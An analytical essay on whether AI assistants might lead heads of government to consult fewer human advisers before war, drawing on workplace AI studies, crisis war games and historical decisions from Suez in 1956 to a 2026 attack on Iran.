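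Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with free access increased the share of their activity devoted to coding by 5.4 percentage points. The share devoted to project management, which mostly means dealing with other people's questions and contributions, fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. These developers also worked in projects with about 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22. They made more changes directly and sent fewer requests for a project's owner to accept a change. According to the researchers, AI allows developers to "bypass collaboration frictions and more easily make unilateral code contributions". In a government, those frictions would include a minister's chance to object.

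The developers' work did not suffer by the available measures. Projects whose developers were eligible for Copilot had 33.9% fewer critical security flaws. The changes also faded. The drop in project management peaked at 27% in the third quarter after the launch, then shrank from the fourth quarter and settled at around 8%. Some of the early decline in contact with other people may have been a novelty effect, or the fading may reflect GitHub's reassessment of who was eligible after a year.

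The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points. If those extra users accounted for the whole 10-point fall in project management, each of them would have had to cut it by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues say they probably undercount Copilot use, because their data omit business licences and the later chat version. Something else may also have changed at the cut-off, although they tested for manipulation of the ranking and found none. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sell Copilot.

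Microsoft researchers found that an AI tool reduced the time workers spent on email but did not significantly change the time they spent in meetings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Immorlica and colleagues (2025) randomly gave workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, documents and video calls, for six months. People who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. Averaged over everyone with access, including those who hardly used it, the drop was 1.3 hours. The researchers' explanation is that workers could change their email habits by themselves, but could change meetings only by coordinating with others.

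Microsoft's report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that about as many firms had significant increases in meeting time as had significant decreases. It suggests that AI summaries may make meetings more effective, so some workers move more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings. In that case, AI complements meetings instead of replacing them. Workers who spent less time reading email replied to as many conversations as their colleagues did, so they were handling the same correspondence faster rather than ignoring people.

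Office meetings held steady at those 66 firms because an employee who wants to skip one has to persuade a manager. A president faces almost no such obstacle and can simply not call a meeting, so the firms' experience should give ministers little reassurance that they will still be consulted.

Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often," one employee said, and some staff reported fewer chances to collaborate. This resembles the strike example, where the leader asks the AI system first because it is free and quick, and then has less need to ask the next person.

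But Anthropic's staff consistently kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, along with decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Leaders who behaved similarly would ask an AI system to explain a treaty but would still ask people whether to go to war. Over six months, though, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's use of Anthropic's coding tool. One engineer compared the change to his use of Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and later even for his daily commute. These are accounts by early users at a company with an interest in the subject, and Claude has been through several generations since.

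### Security experts and AI advice

National security experts sounded more cautious in an exercise that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The participants, who specialized in technology or the region, worked through a hypothetical crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. At one point, the researchers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it would recommend what it did, and to weigh its recommendations against the views of the human experts around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI became "just another voice in the process" and might slow decisions down.

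The model can account for this result, even though it predicts that an easily consulted AI system will drive out human advice. The human experts were already in the room, so consulting them took almost no effort, and the model predicts that a leader will keep consulting advisers who are that easy to reach. A leader alone in his study at night, by contrast, has to decide whether to wake someone up. The assistant was also hypothetical, so the participants could not learn whether it was reliable, and they had no political reason to avoid an unwelcome opinion. The exercise is good evidence about how people treat AI in a meeting the leader has already called, but weak evidence about whether he would call one. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how many experts took part.

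One expert told Chivvis and Kavanagh that having AI at a national security meeting would be like having Henry Kissinger at the table. Others might hesitate to challenge it, especially under time pressure, and the group could converge on the AI's answer. The leader would then hear fewer independent opinions, even with every adviser in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh think officials could instead use AI to look for flaws in their preferred plan or to check that they have considered the main alternatives. They argue that the outcome would depend heavily on how much training and experience the officials had with the system.

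*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes another Taiwan exercise, run by George Mason University in December 2023. A group of people played an American Deputies Committee in a crisis with China, and GPT-4 separately played the same committee. GPT-4 proposed measures that the human players had not considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them.

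In that exercise AI would have complemented the committee, because it supplied breadth that the players lacked under pressure. But GPT-4 was unreliable. It left some questions unanswered and kept to its initial priorities while the humans shifted theirs towards longer-term aims. It was also more cautious than the human committee, which was readier to threaten force. The Americans playing China backed down against the humans but attacked two of Taiwan's outlying islands when they faced GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones ran the game once and without a robust control, so the ending may have been chance. Still, the game illustrates that a leader who replaced his deputies with an AI system would not necessarily lose advice urging restraint.

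Both exercises took place before most of today's AI systems existed. A more recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tests how far future officers defer to AI. It surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

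In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues caution that some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer, not because they distrusted the algorithm. People who stick with their first answer will tend to accept an AI system's agreement and discount its objections. If leaders do the same, AI will rarely raise the doubts that would make a confident leader consult his advisers.

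Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers told them an adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference. If political leaders are similar, an AI system's reputation will matter more than the fact that it is a machine, and a leader may judge the system by a few lucky forecasts or by what the company selling it claims.

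The study is a limited guide to decisions on war. The cadets were in their early twenties and were identifying pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake and a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues also compared groups surveyed three years apart, a period when many people first used AI chatbots, though they argue that this does not undermine the comparison. Participants could not choose whether to seek advice, and that choice would determine the size of a leader's circle.

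### From office workers to heads of government

Heads of government could be quicker than office workers to drop human advice because asking for it is riskier for them. A developer who requests a review risks losing a day, while a president who consults a minister about a secret strike risks a leak or a resignation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weaker developers shifted away from project management more than stronger ones did. By analogy, leaders who know little about foreign affairs might rely on AI most, even though they most need specialists. This is plausible, but it extends a finding about programmers to a very different group.

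Other differences suggest that leaders would consult more people than the developers did. The developers' colleagues mostly knew things that an AI system could also learn from public code, whereas a leader's advisers have secret intelligence, personal contacts and control of the forces that would carry out his orders. The stakes are also far higher, and people tend to check more when a mistake would be terrible. Anthropic's staff preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily verify or that did not matter much, but a decision to go to war is hard to verify and matters a great deal.

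Those engineers could also learn when to trust Claude because they could run its code and see whether it worked. A leader may get one answer about one war, and the outcome may take years to become clear and depend on many other things. He could stay sceptical of AI because he has never seen it proved right on such a question, or trust it too much because it explained something else well. Neither the workplace studies nor the crisis exercises can settle which is more likely.

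In the strike example and most of the experiments, advice also arrives because somebody asks for it. In government, much of it arrives unrequested. Intelligence agencies send warnings, ministers telephone, and an aide may bring in a general whom the leader did not plan to see. A leader with an AI system may consult fewer people and still hear from about as many who contact him unasked, provided they know there is something to advise on.

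## How did decision circles narrow before past wars?

Leaders left people out of decisions about war long before they could consult AI. In Britain in 1956 and 2003, and in Moscow in 1979 and 2022, a handful of people decided on an invasion. Lawyers, ministers, generals and diplomats who would normally have had a say learned of it late or objected without effect. In most of these cases the leader could have guessed their advice, and in at least one he avoided asking for it for that reason.

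### Why circles shrink

Charles Hermann, an American political scientist, argued in 1963 that organisations in a crisis tend towards a "contraction of authority". In his article, reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008), this can mean that decisions move up to more senior people, that fewer people take part in them, or that the same few people have to make more of them. Hermann expected this to put more strain on those at the top, which would make them rely on fewer sources of information. In August 1914, for example, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, and his staff stuck to their plan of attack and neglected warnings from field commanders that German troops were about to outflank the French.

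Hermann also cites the psychologist Dean Pruitt, who studied officials in an American government department and found that they consulted fewer people under time pressure. Problems that were more dangerous to American aims, however, required a more senior signature and more coordination. These findings suggest that time pressure reduces the number of people involved, and that danger alone may increase it.

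Hermann was thinking of surprise threats that leave little time to respond. The four invasions fit that description poorly, because the leaders who ordered them had months to think. Other motives kept their circles small. A leader may fear that a larger group will leak the plan, want to skip the meetings needed to settle disagreements, or trust only people who are personally loyal to him. He may also know that a particular adviser will say no, and prefer not to hear it officially.

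### Suez, 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. According to *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis*, the British government initially had the country, Parliament and its allies behind it but lost that unity within three months. In late October, British, French and Israeli representatives secretly agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then send troops, supposedly to separate the two armies. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, and Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, arranged this with a few officials. The Cabinet approved the use of force without seeing the agreement.

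Eden did not consult the Law Officers (the attorney general and the solicitor general), the government's highest legal authority. He also excluded Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser. Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister who resigned over Suez, later recalled that Eden complained that lawyers were always against doing anything and told him to keep them out of a political matter.

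Eden relied instead on Lord Kilmuir, the lord chancellor, whose view the British legal blog Head of Legal (2016) describes as more convenient. Kilmuir had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, so Eden still had legal expertise to draw on. But advising the government on the law was not part of the lord chancellor's job, as Fitzmaurice pointed out in a letter that Head of Legal (2017) reproduces.

The excluded lawyers' opinion survives in the papers of the attorney general, Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller. He wrote to Kilmuir on 12 October, while the government was still planning the invasion, and drafted a memorandum on the Law Officers' view, according to Head of Legal. On 1 November, the day after British aircraft began bombing Egypt, he wrote to Lloyd that he was "troubled about the legal basis for the action", and sent Eden a copy. Head of Legal's *The Suez file* (2016) also cites a letter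 he wrote that day to R. A. Butler, who was about to defend the government in the Commons. In it, Manningham-Buller said he knew of no Egyptian threat to British nationals, and suggested a justification that did not depend on the law. Fitzmaurice agreed with him that the action had no legal basis.

If Eden had formally asked the lawyers in October, he would have heard what he expected, but their answer could still have made the operation harder. Head of Legal, relaying a newspaper account of the released files, reports that Fitzmaurice said the two Law Officers had "seriously considered" resigning. They stayed, and the public did not learn their opinion. If they had resigned before the bombing, Parliament would have learned, while ministers could still call off the attack, that the government's own lawyers thought it illegal.

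Financial pressure stopped Eden, and the lawyers' objection had little to do with it. Investors sold sterling, and the United States would not help to support it while British troops kept fighting. In September, Sir Edward Bridges, the senior civil servant at the Treasury, had warned the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, that the currency could not withstand Britain acting without American support. Times Higher Education reports that Sir Pierson Dixon, the ambassador to the United Nations, had also told the government not to expect the Security Council to endorse force. So some of the most useful warnings did reach ministers. Eden ordered a ceasefire from midnight on 6 November and resigned in January 1957.

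### Afghanistan, 1979

In September 1979 Hafizullah Amin overthrew Nur Muhammad Taraki, Afghanistan's communist leader, and had him killed. Days earlier, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had received Taraki in Moscow and promised him protection. Until then the Soviet leadership had refused repeated Afghan requests for troops. Even in late October, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, KGB head Yuri Andropov and party official Boris Ponomarev recommended that Moscow keep working with Amin. On 12 December the leadership approved an invasion to remove him.

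Sources differ on how many people made the decision to send Soviet troops to Afghanistan. Kornienko (1994), in *When and Why the Decision to Send Troops [to Afghanistan] Was Made* names five: Brezhnev, Andropov, Ustinov, Gromyko and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. Georgy Kornienko was Gromyko's deputy. But the handwritten resolution in Bukovsky Archive's *Situation in “A* (2016) lists ten full members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and one candidate member as present. Three absent members added their signatures on 25 and 26 December, when Soviet troops were already crossing the border. Both accounts could be right if a few men made the decision and the rest signed, and Kornienko does say that the resolution came afterwards.

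The one missing signature is that of Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, who opposed intervention and was absent. The Russian military historian Aleksandr Lyakhovskiy treats his absence as significant, but Kornienko recalled that Kosygin was simply ill that day.

The leaders also stopped asking people who knew the country. *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul* (Lyakhovskiy, 2007) describes how Ustinov treated General Ivan Pavlovskiy, a deputy defence minister who had just spent two months in Afghanistan. Pavlovskiy thought the Afghan army could be made capable of dealing with the rebels. Ustinov did not see him until about two weeks after his return, and then told him he had not analysed the situation at all. Aleksandr Puzanov, who had been ambassador in Kabul for more than seven years, came home on 21 November, and nobody in the leadership asked for his opinion.

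Ustinov and his colleagues preferred the KGB's reports. *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU* (Lyakhovskiy 1995) recounts a meeting just before the decision between Ustinov and Major General Vasily Zaplatin, an adviser to the Afghan army. Zaplatin said that the Soviet special services had exaggerated the danger. Ustinov showed him a telegram from the KGB's representative in Kabul and complained that the people on the spot could not agree, "but we need to make a decision". Ustinov took the disagreement as permission to pick a side, though it could have been a reason to wait.

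Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was overruled after all the key decision-makers had heard his objection. On 10 December Ustinov told him to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 troops. Ogarkov replied that this was too few to stabilise Afghanistan and called the plan reckless. Later that day, in Brezhnev's office, he warned that an invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Andropov cut him off. *Summary of a meeting on Afghanistan* (Lyakhovskiy, 1999) gives his words as "Stick to military affairs!"

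That quotation comes from General Valentin Varennikov, one of Ogarkov's deputies. He told the story after the war had gone badly, and he had reason to put the General Staff in a good light. Kornienko remembers the generals making a narrower case. They argued that they could not control Afghanistan without weakening the forces facing Europe and China, and pointed to the American experience in Vietnam. But both men agree that the generals objected.

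Yevgeny Chazov, a doctor who treated Brezhnev, called it a myth that only a narrow group knew the invasion of Afghanistan was coming. Hundreds of party advisers, KGB officers and military intelligence officers had been sending reports to Moscow, and he regarded the decision as the work of many people. Some of them pushed for war. Kornienko describes Andropov, the KGB chairman, as a hostage of his own staff, who portrayed Amin as an American agent and overestimated how much the Soviet Union could change in Kabul. If Brezhnev had consulted more KGB officers, he would probably have heard more reasons to invade.

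The war lasted until February 1989. Almost 15,000 Soviet troops died and 54,000 were wounded, according to Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*.

### Iraq, 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair had sometimes involved larger groups of ministers in decisions about military action. Lord Wilson, his cabinet secretary until 2002, counted 21 ministerial discussions of Iraq between January 1998 and January 1999, around the time of a short bombing campaign. He counted another 46 ministerial meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the Cabinet's Defence and Overseas Policy Committee last met on Iraq in March 1999, four years before the invasion. In April 2002, a Ministry of Defence official advised that a committee should decide even on preparatory steps.

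The Iraq Inquiry identified 11 points between December 2001 and March 2003 at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy, based on advice agreed between departments. These included the offer of British ground forces to American planners in October 2002 and the need for robust planning for postwar Iraq. Blair instead settled most questions with Straw and Hoon. Hoon wrote that Blair was so worried about leaks that he did not normally expect to make key decisions in Cabinet.

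Blair's office also delayed awkward legal advice. In December 2002 officials instructed the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, not to respond immediately, and Blair's aides told him they did not yet want his advice. Goldsmith gave Blair a draft in January and, as instructed, did not send it to Straw or Hoon.

On 7 March Goldsmith advised that there was a reasonable case for war without another UN resolution, but that getting one was the safest course and a court might well disagree with him. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, and Clare Short did not see this advice. By the time the full Cabinet met on 17 March, Goldsmith had taken a firmer view that war would be lawful, and ministers received a short statement that left out the opposing arguments. None of those who had read the longer advice asked him why he had changed his mind, so including more ministers would have helped only if one of them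 had been willing to ask.

Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, had already criticised these habits in his 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. He warned that the "informality and circumscribed character" of the government's procedures reduced the scope for informed collective judgement. The Independent reported that officials often briefed ministers orally, so other members of the Cabinet could not prepare for discussion. According to Gresham College's *The Gresham Cabinet Reader*, Sir Michael Quinlan, once the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, found it remarkable that Butler had raised the matter, since it stretched his remit. Blair accepted that such groups should in future work as formal committees.

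The Institute for Government thinks that the Inquiry paid too little attention to the American timetable, which left the British little room for discussion. That is a fair point about the last weeks, but it hardly explains why no committee met in the spring of 2002. The Inquiry said only that a committee might have spotted some of the risks and corrected some of the poor planning for the occupation. The people whom Blair left out could have kept Britain out of the war or sent it in better prepared, but American forces would almost certainly have invaded anyway. The war killed 179 British service personnel and far more Iraqis, and the occupying forces found no stocks of the weapons that had justified it.

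### Ukraine, 2022

No public inquiry or open archive documents Russia's decision to invade Ukraine, so accounts of it rely on journalists' anonymous sources and on what Vladimir Putin chose to show on television.

On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Russian television showed Putin asking the members of his Security Council one by one whether to recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hedged, Putin told him to speak plainly. *Why the USSR Sent Troops into Kabul in December 1979*, a master's paper with a later introduction, compares the scene to the Kremlin of 1979, where a group of elderly men decided on war alone. The roles match less well than the ages, because Brezhnev was incapacitated for much of 1979 and his ministers led him towards the decision, whereas in 2022 Putin led and his officials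 repeated what he wanted.

The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine only hours before it began, and that Putin had planned it with a few military and security chiefs. Putin probably kept the group small because he wanted secrecy and loyalty. He had also cut himself off from most people during the pandemic, which would have made it easy to consult almost nobody.

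At least one objection was public before the invasion, and Putin could have read it without widening his circle. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel and former General Staff officer, dismissed predictions of a quick victory in a Russian military newspaper and wrote that Ukrainians would fight. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within six weeks. Secrecy made their task harder, because many soldiers and junior commanders did not know until the last moment that they were going to war.

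### A small circle in 1962 and a wide one in 1965

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered about a dozen officials, later known as the Executive Committee (ExComm), and kept the discovery secret from the public, Congress and most of his own government. That first day he and most of the others expected to bomb the missile sites.

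Over the following days the group debated and decided against an immediate attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a blockade. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted to bomb, and so did the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. An air force commander admitted that he could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

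This was a narrow circle, and secrecy seems to have helped it. Because nobody outside it knew about the missiles, Kennedy had most of a week before he had to act, and his advisers could change their minds without embarrassment. He also stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would talk freely. The circle shrank again on the evening of 27 October, when Kennedy and a few members of ExComm agreed to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. They kept this from the Joint Chiefs and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson. A wider group might have blocked the concession or leaked it.

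Johnson consulted far more widely as president in July 1965, when his commander in Vietnam was asking for many more troops. Ball, still at the State Department, wrote to him on 1 July proposing a compromise settlement. He warned that once American troops began to take heavy casualties, the country would find it almost impossible to turn back. On 21 July Johnson let Ball argue his case in front of the other senior advisers and questioned him at length. He then met the military chiefs, and at Camp David he heard Clark Clifford, a trusted friend, oppose the build-up too. On 28 July he announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. But Johnson shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of the Vietnam deliberations for much of the year after Humphrey sent him a memorandum in February arguing against escalation.

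Ball was right about the casualties, and Johnson had heard him out. But McNamara, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and the military chiefs all disagreed with Ball. The consultation may have been partly for show. While McNamara was still in Saigon in mid-July 1965, his deputy cabled him that the president intended to approve most of the troops requested. Ball had been on the winning side in 1962, when Kennedy had not made up his mind and the blockade allowed him to act without bombing anyone. He lost in 1965, when he could offer Johnson only a settlement that looked like defeat.

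### The wars that did not happen

The wars that Eden and Blair chose went badly, so historians know a great deal about how they made those decisions. Governments rarely hold inquiries into invasions that a prime minister briefly considered and dropped. If he discussed the idea with only two people, there may be no minutes either. The known cases therefore over-represent narrow circles that chose war.

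Suppose leaders face 100 crises and handle 80 with a small circle and 20 with a wide one, and one crisis in ten ends in war regardless of the circle's size. Small circles would then have decided eight of the ten wars. A historian who studied only the wars might blame the small circles, although in this example their size makes no difference. To find an effect, the historian would also need to know how often small circles kept the peace, which is seldom recorded. Statistical studies that include disputes that did not end in war are one way around this problem.

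Sometimes the records do survive. Kennedy secretly taped ExComm, and after the Soviet archives opened, historians could read how the Politburo dealt with Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. On 10 December 1981, almost exactly two years after the Afghan decision, Andropov told his colleagues that they did not intend to send troops, even if Solidarity took power. The group had hardly changed. Brezhnev, Suslov, Gromyko and Ustinov were still in it, and they still settled matters among themselves. By then, however, they had an unpromising war in Afghanistan and expected heavy Western sanctions. If the Polish records had stayed closed, historians of decision-making would know these men only as the group that invaded Afghanistan.

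The same bias affects which excluded advisers people remember. Ogarkov's objections are famous because the war went as he feared. An adviser who wrongly predicted disaster before a quick victory has less reason to write about it and would have fewer readers.

### Would an AI system have made these exclusions easier?

Eden wanted to avoid an objection he could predict. Of the motives in these cases, this is the one AI serves most directly, provided the leader needs an argument only to satisfy himself or a few colleagues. An AI system could have drafted a legal case for Eden in minutes, but he already had Kilmuir, who could also defend the operation in the House of Lords. AI would matter more to a leader without someone like Kilmuir. AI would not have changed the Law Officers' right to be asked or their power to resign.

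In Moscow, Ustinov stopped listening to Pavlovskiy and Zaplatin once he had a KGB account he trusted. A leader could likewise treat an AI system's answer as a reason to stop asking the people who had been there. A system given only the KGB's telegrams would have repeated their mistakes. If it had also been given Pavlovskiy's and Zaplatin's assessments, it could have shown where the reports conflicted, though Ustinov knew that they did. It could not have helped Ogarkov, who had already made his case to Brezhnev in person.

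AI would have suited Blair, who wanted speed and feared leaks. He drafted many of his own notes to Bush, and an AI system would have let him write longer and better-informed ones without asking the Foreign Office for help. It could also have prepared a committee paper on the occupation of Iraq at short notice, if he had wanted the committee to meet.

At least in the early stages, AI could help a leader most when his motive is secrecy, as Putin's was. A president could explore sanctions, gas exports or the history of occupations without his foreign minister or central bank learning that he was interested. Khodaryonok's article was published, so an AI system could have found and summarised it. A single honest question about the chances of a quick victory might have brought up the article's warning, but Putin would have had to ask it. The soldiers would still have gone in unprepared, because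 the army could not rehearse a plan it had not been told about.

Johnson shut out Humphrey after reading his objection. He had plenty of other advisers who favoured the build-up, so he would not have needed an AI system to replace Humphrey. Kennedy excluded people to keep the deliberations secret, and with an AI system he might have thought he could manage with even fewer advisers. He kept Llewellyn Thompson, among others, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally. When Kennedy doubted on 27 October that he could get the missiles out of Cuba by negotiation, Thompson disagreed, telling him that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion.

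## Who was in the room before the 2026 Iran war?

Nine advisers attended Donald Trump's last meeting before he attacked Iran in February 2026. To prevent leaks, the White House had left out most of the cabinet, including the treasury and energy secretaries. Press accounts of the decision do not mention Trump consulting an AI system. They report that he heard the main objections to the war, some several times, so a lack of warnings explains only part of what went wrong.

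### From the Israeli presentation to the order

Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan of The New York Times reconstructed the decision for a book from anonymous interviews. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* reprints their account. On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to the White House to argue for a joint attack. In the Situation Room, he told Trump that bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missiles within a few weeks. He said Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf, and was unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. He also said that Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, would help stir up protests, and that the Iranian opposition might then overthrow the government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

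Seven senior Americans joined Trump for the presentation. They were Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser; Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary; General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; John Ratcliffe, the CIA director; and the envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Other cabinet secretaries did not know the meeting was happening. Vice-President JD Vance was in Azerbaijan and could not get back in time.

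American analysts checked the Israeli claims overnight. The next day two senior intelligence officials told Trump's advisers that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They did not believe that a popular uprising or a new secular government would follow. When Trump arrived, Ratcliffe called the regime-change scenarios "farcical", and Rubio agreed in cruder terms. Caine said the Israelis routinely oversold their plans because they needed American help. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem". He was still interested in killing Iran's leaders and destroying its armed forces.

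Over the following days, Caine warned that a major campaign would drastically reduce American weapons stocks, including missile interceptors, and he saw no clear way to replace them quickly. He also said the Strait of Hormuz would be extremely hard to secure. Trump assumed that Iran's government would give in before it closed the strait.

Vance objected most. He told Trump in front of colleagues that a war could cause chaos in the region and heavy casualties, and that many voters would see it as a betrayal. At first he wanted no strikes, then he argued for limited ones. Once he thought Trump had settled on a large campaign, he pushed for overwhelming force to end it quickly.

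Two developments in late February affected the timing. Kushner and Witkoff reported that a nuclear agreement with Iran would take months to negotiate, and new intelligence indicated that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground, where aircraft could hit them. On 26 February Trump met his advisers for about an hour and a half and asked each for a view. The group included Vance, Wiles, Ratcliffe, Caine, Hegseth and Rubio, as well as the White House counsel, David Warrington, the communications director, Steven Cheung, and the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt.

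Vance told Trump, "You know I think this is a bad idea," but promised to support him. Rubio opposed a war for regime change but said destroying Iran's missile programme was achievable. Hegseth thought they would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now. Warrington said the plan was legally permissible. Ratcliffe and Caine did not say whether to attack. The next afternoon, 22 minutes before Caine's deadline, Trump sent the order: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck."

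The attack began on 28 February and killed Khamenei. Several advisers told Haberman and Swan that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before he gave the order. If the advisers are right, the final meeting could have changed the date of the attack but probably not the decision to launch it.

### The people left out and the Strait of Hormuz

The planning group excluded Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, although they would have to manage any disruption to oil supplies. It also excluded Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies. The two officials in charge of publicity attended the last meeting.

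About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Soon after the attack began, Iran threatened to fire on tankers, commercial shipping stopped and oil prices rose. In *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues reported for CNN that senior officials had admitted to lawmakers in classified briefings that they had not planned for a closure. The officials had thought a closure would hurt Iran more than the United States, partly because Iran had made empty threats about the strait after American strikes in June 2025. Hegseth called the claim that officials had underestimated the danger "patently ridiculous".

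Parts of the government had long expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz after a major attack. Former officials who took part in American war games about Iran told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they repeatedly reached that conclusion. Dennis Ross, who worked in Barack Obama's White House, said the strait was the first thing they focused on every time.

Caine and Vance also raised the strait with Trump. The Treasury and the Energy Department could have added estimates of how much oil would be lost and for how long, and prepared measures in advance. Instead, the government improvised. Trump waited more than 48 hours after the war began to speak publicly about naval escorts and government-backed insurance for tankers. Almost two weeks into the war, Wright said the navy was "simply not ready" to provide escorts. The Treasury temporarily lifted sanctions on Russian oil stranded at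 sea. Preparing these steps would not have kept the strait open, but it might have limited the rise in prices.

Bessent and Wright might not have argued for restraint. Ten days before the attack, Wright told an interviewer that he was not worried about oil supplies, because prices in June 2025 "blipped up and then went back down", according to *How Trump and his advisers miscalculated Iran's response to war* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Business Times. If he had said this in the Situation Room, he would have strengthened Trump's belief in a quick war. His department's analysts might have been more useful than Wright.

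It is also unclear how far the White House excluded the two secretaries. Cohen and colleagues describe them as key players in planning and execution, and report that officials from their departments attended some planning meetings. The New York Times reported that Trump had told both secretaries to prepare options for a rise in oil prices. They may have worked on the economic measures without attending the small meetings about whether to attack. But according to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, an assistant treasury secretary later told Senate staff that he knew of no Treasury officials analysing energy markets before the war.

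Trump did not bypass Gabbard entirely. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that he called her to the Oval Office days before the attack to ask whether a full assault was a good idea. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, she warned that Iran might close the strait and attack American forces, and that killing Khamenei could bring in a harder-line government more interested in nuclear weapons. Trump decided against her advice. Her absence from the Situation Room may still have mattered, because she could not back up Vance there or answer Hegseth.

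### A smaller National Security Council

The White House had already cut the staff who would normally bring the departments into a decision to go to war. In January 2025, three days into Trump's term, it sent home 160 officials on loan to the National Security Council from other parts of government, according to Campbell's *The “Anti-Strategic President” Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran* (2026). It made more cuts in May 2025. According to Ynetnews, three sources told CNN that pressure from Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who considered the staff disloyal, contributed to the cuts. The post of senior director for Israel and Iran was still vacant in August 2026, more than five months into the war.

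Reported figures for the size of the National Security Council staff differ widely. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put it at 350 in May 2025, with cuts expected to halve it. A Reuters report from the same week, carried by RNZ, said the staff had numbered more than 300 under Joe Biden, was already less than half that size under Trump before the May cuts, and would end up at around 50. CNN later reported a fall from about 200 at the start of Trump's term to less than half that. Defense One's *The National Security Council is missing in action* gives about 150 after the cuts.

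Some of these counts probably include support staff, while others include only policy experts. A former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *White House Dismisses Scores of National Security Council Staff* said Biden had 186 policy staff towards the end of his term, far below the total of more than 300. NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished National Security Council* reports that Trump had fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, when he bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Axios may also have counted officials whom the White House had already sent home. The sources agree that the staff shrank by at least half. However, a White House official told NOTUS that the council had been refilling posts, and the sources do not give its size in February 2026.

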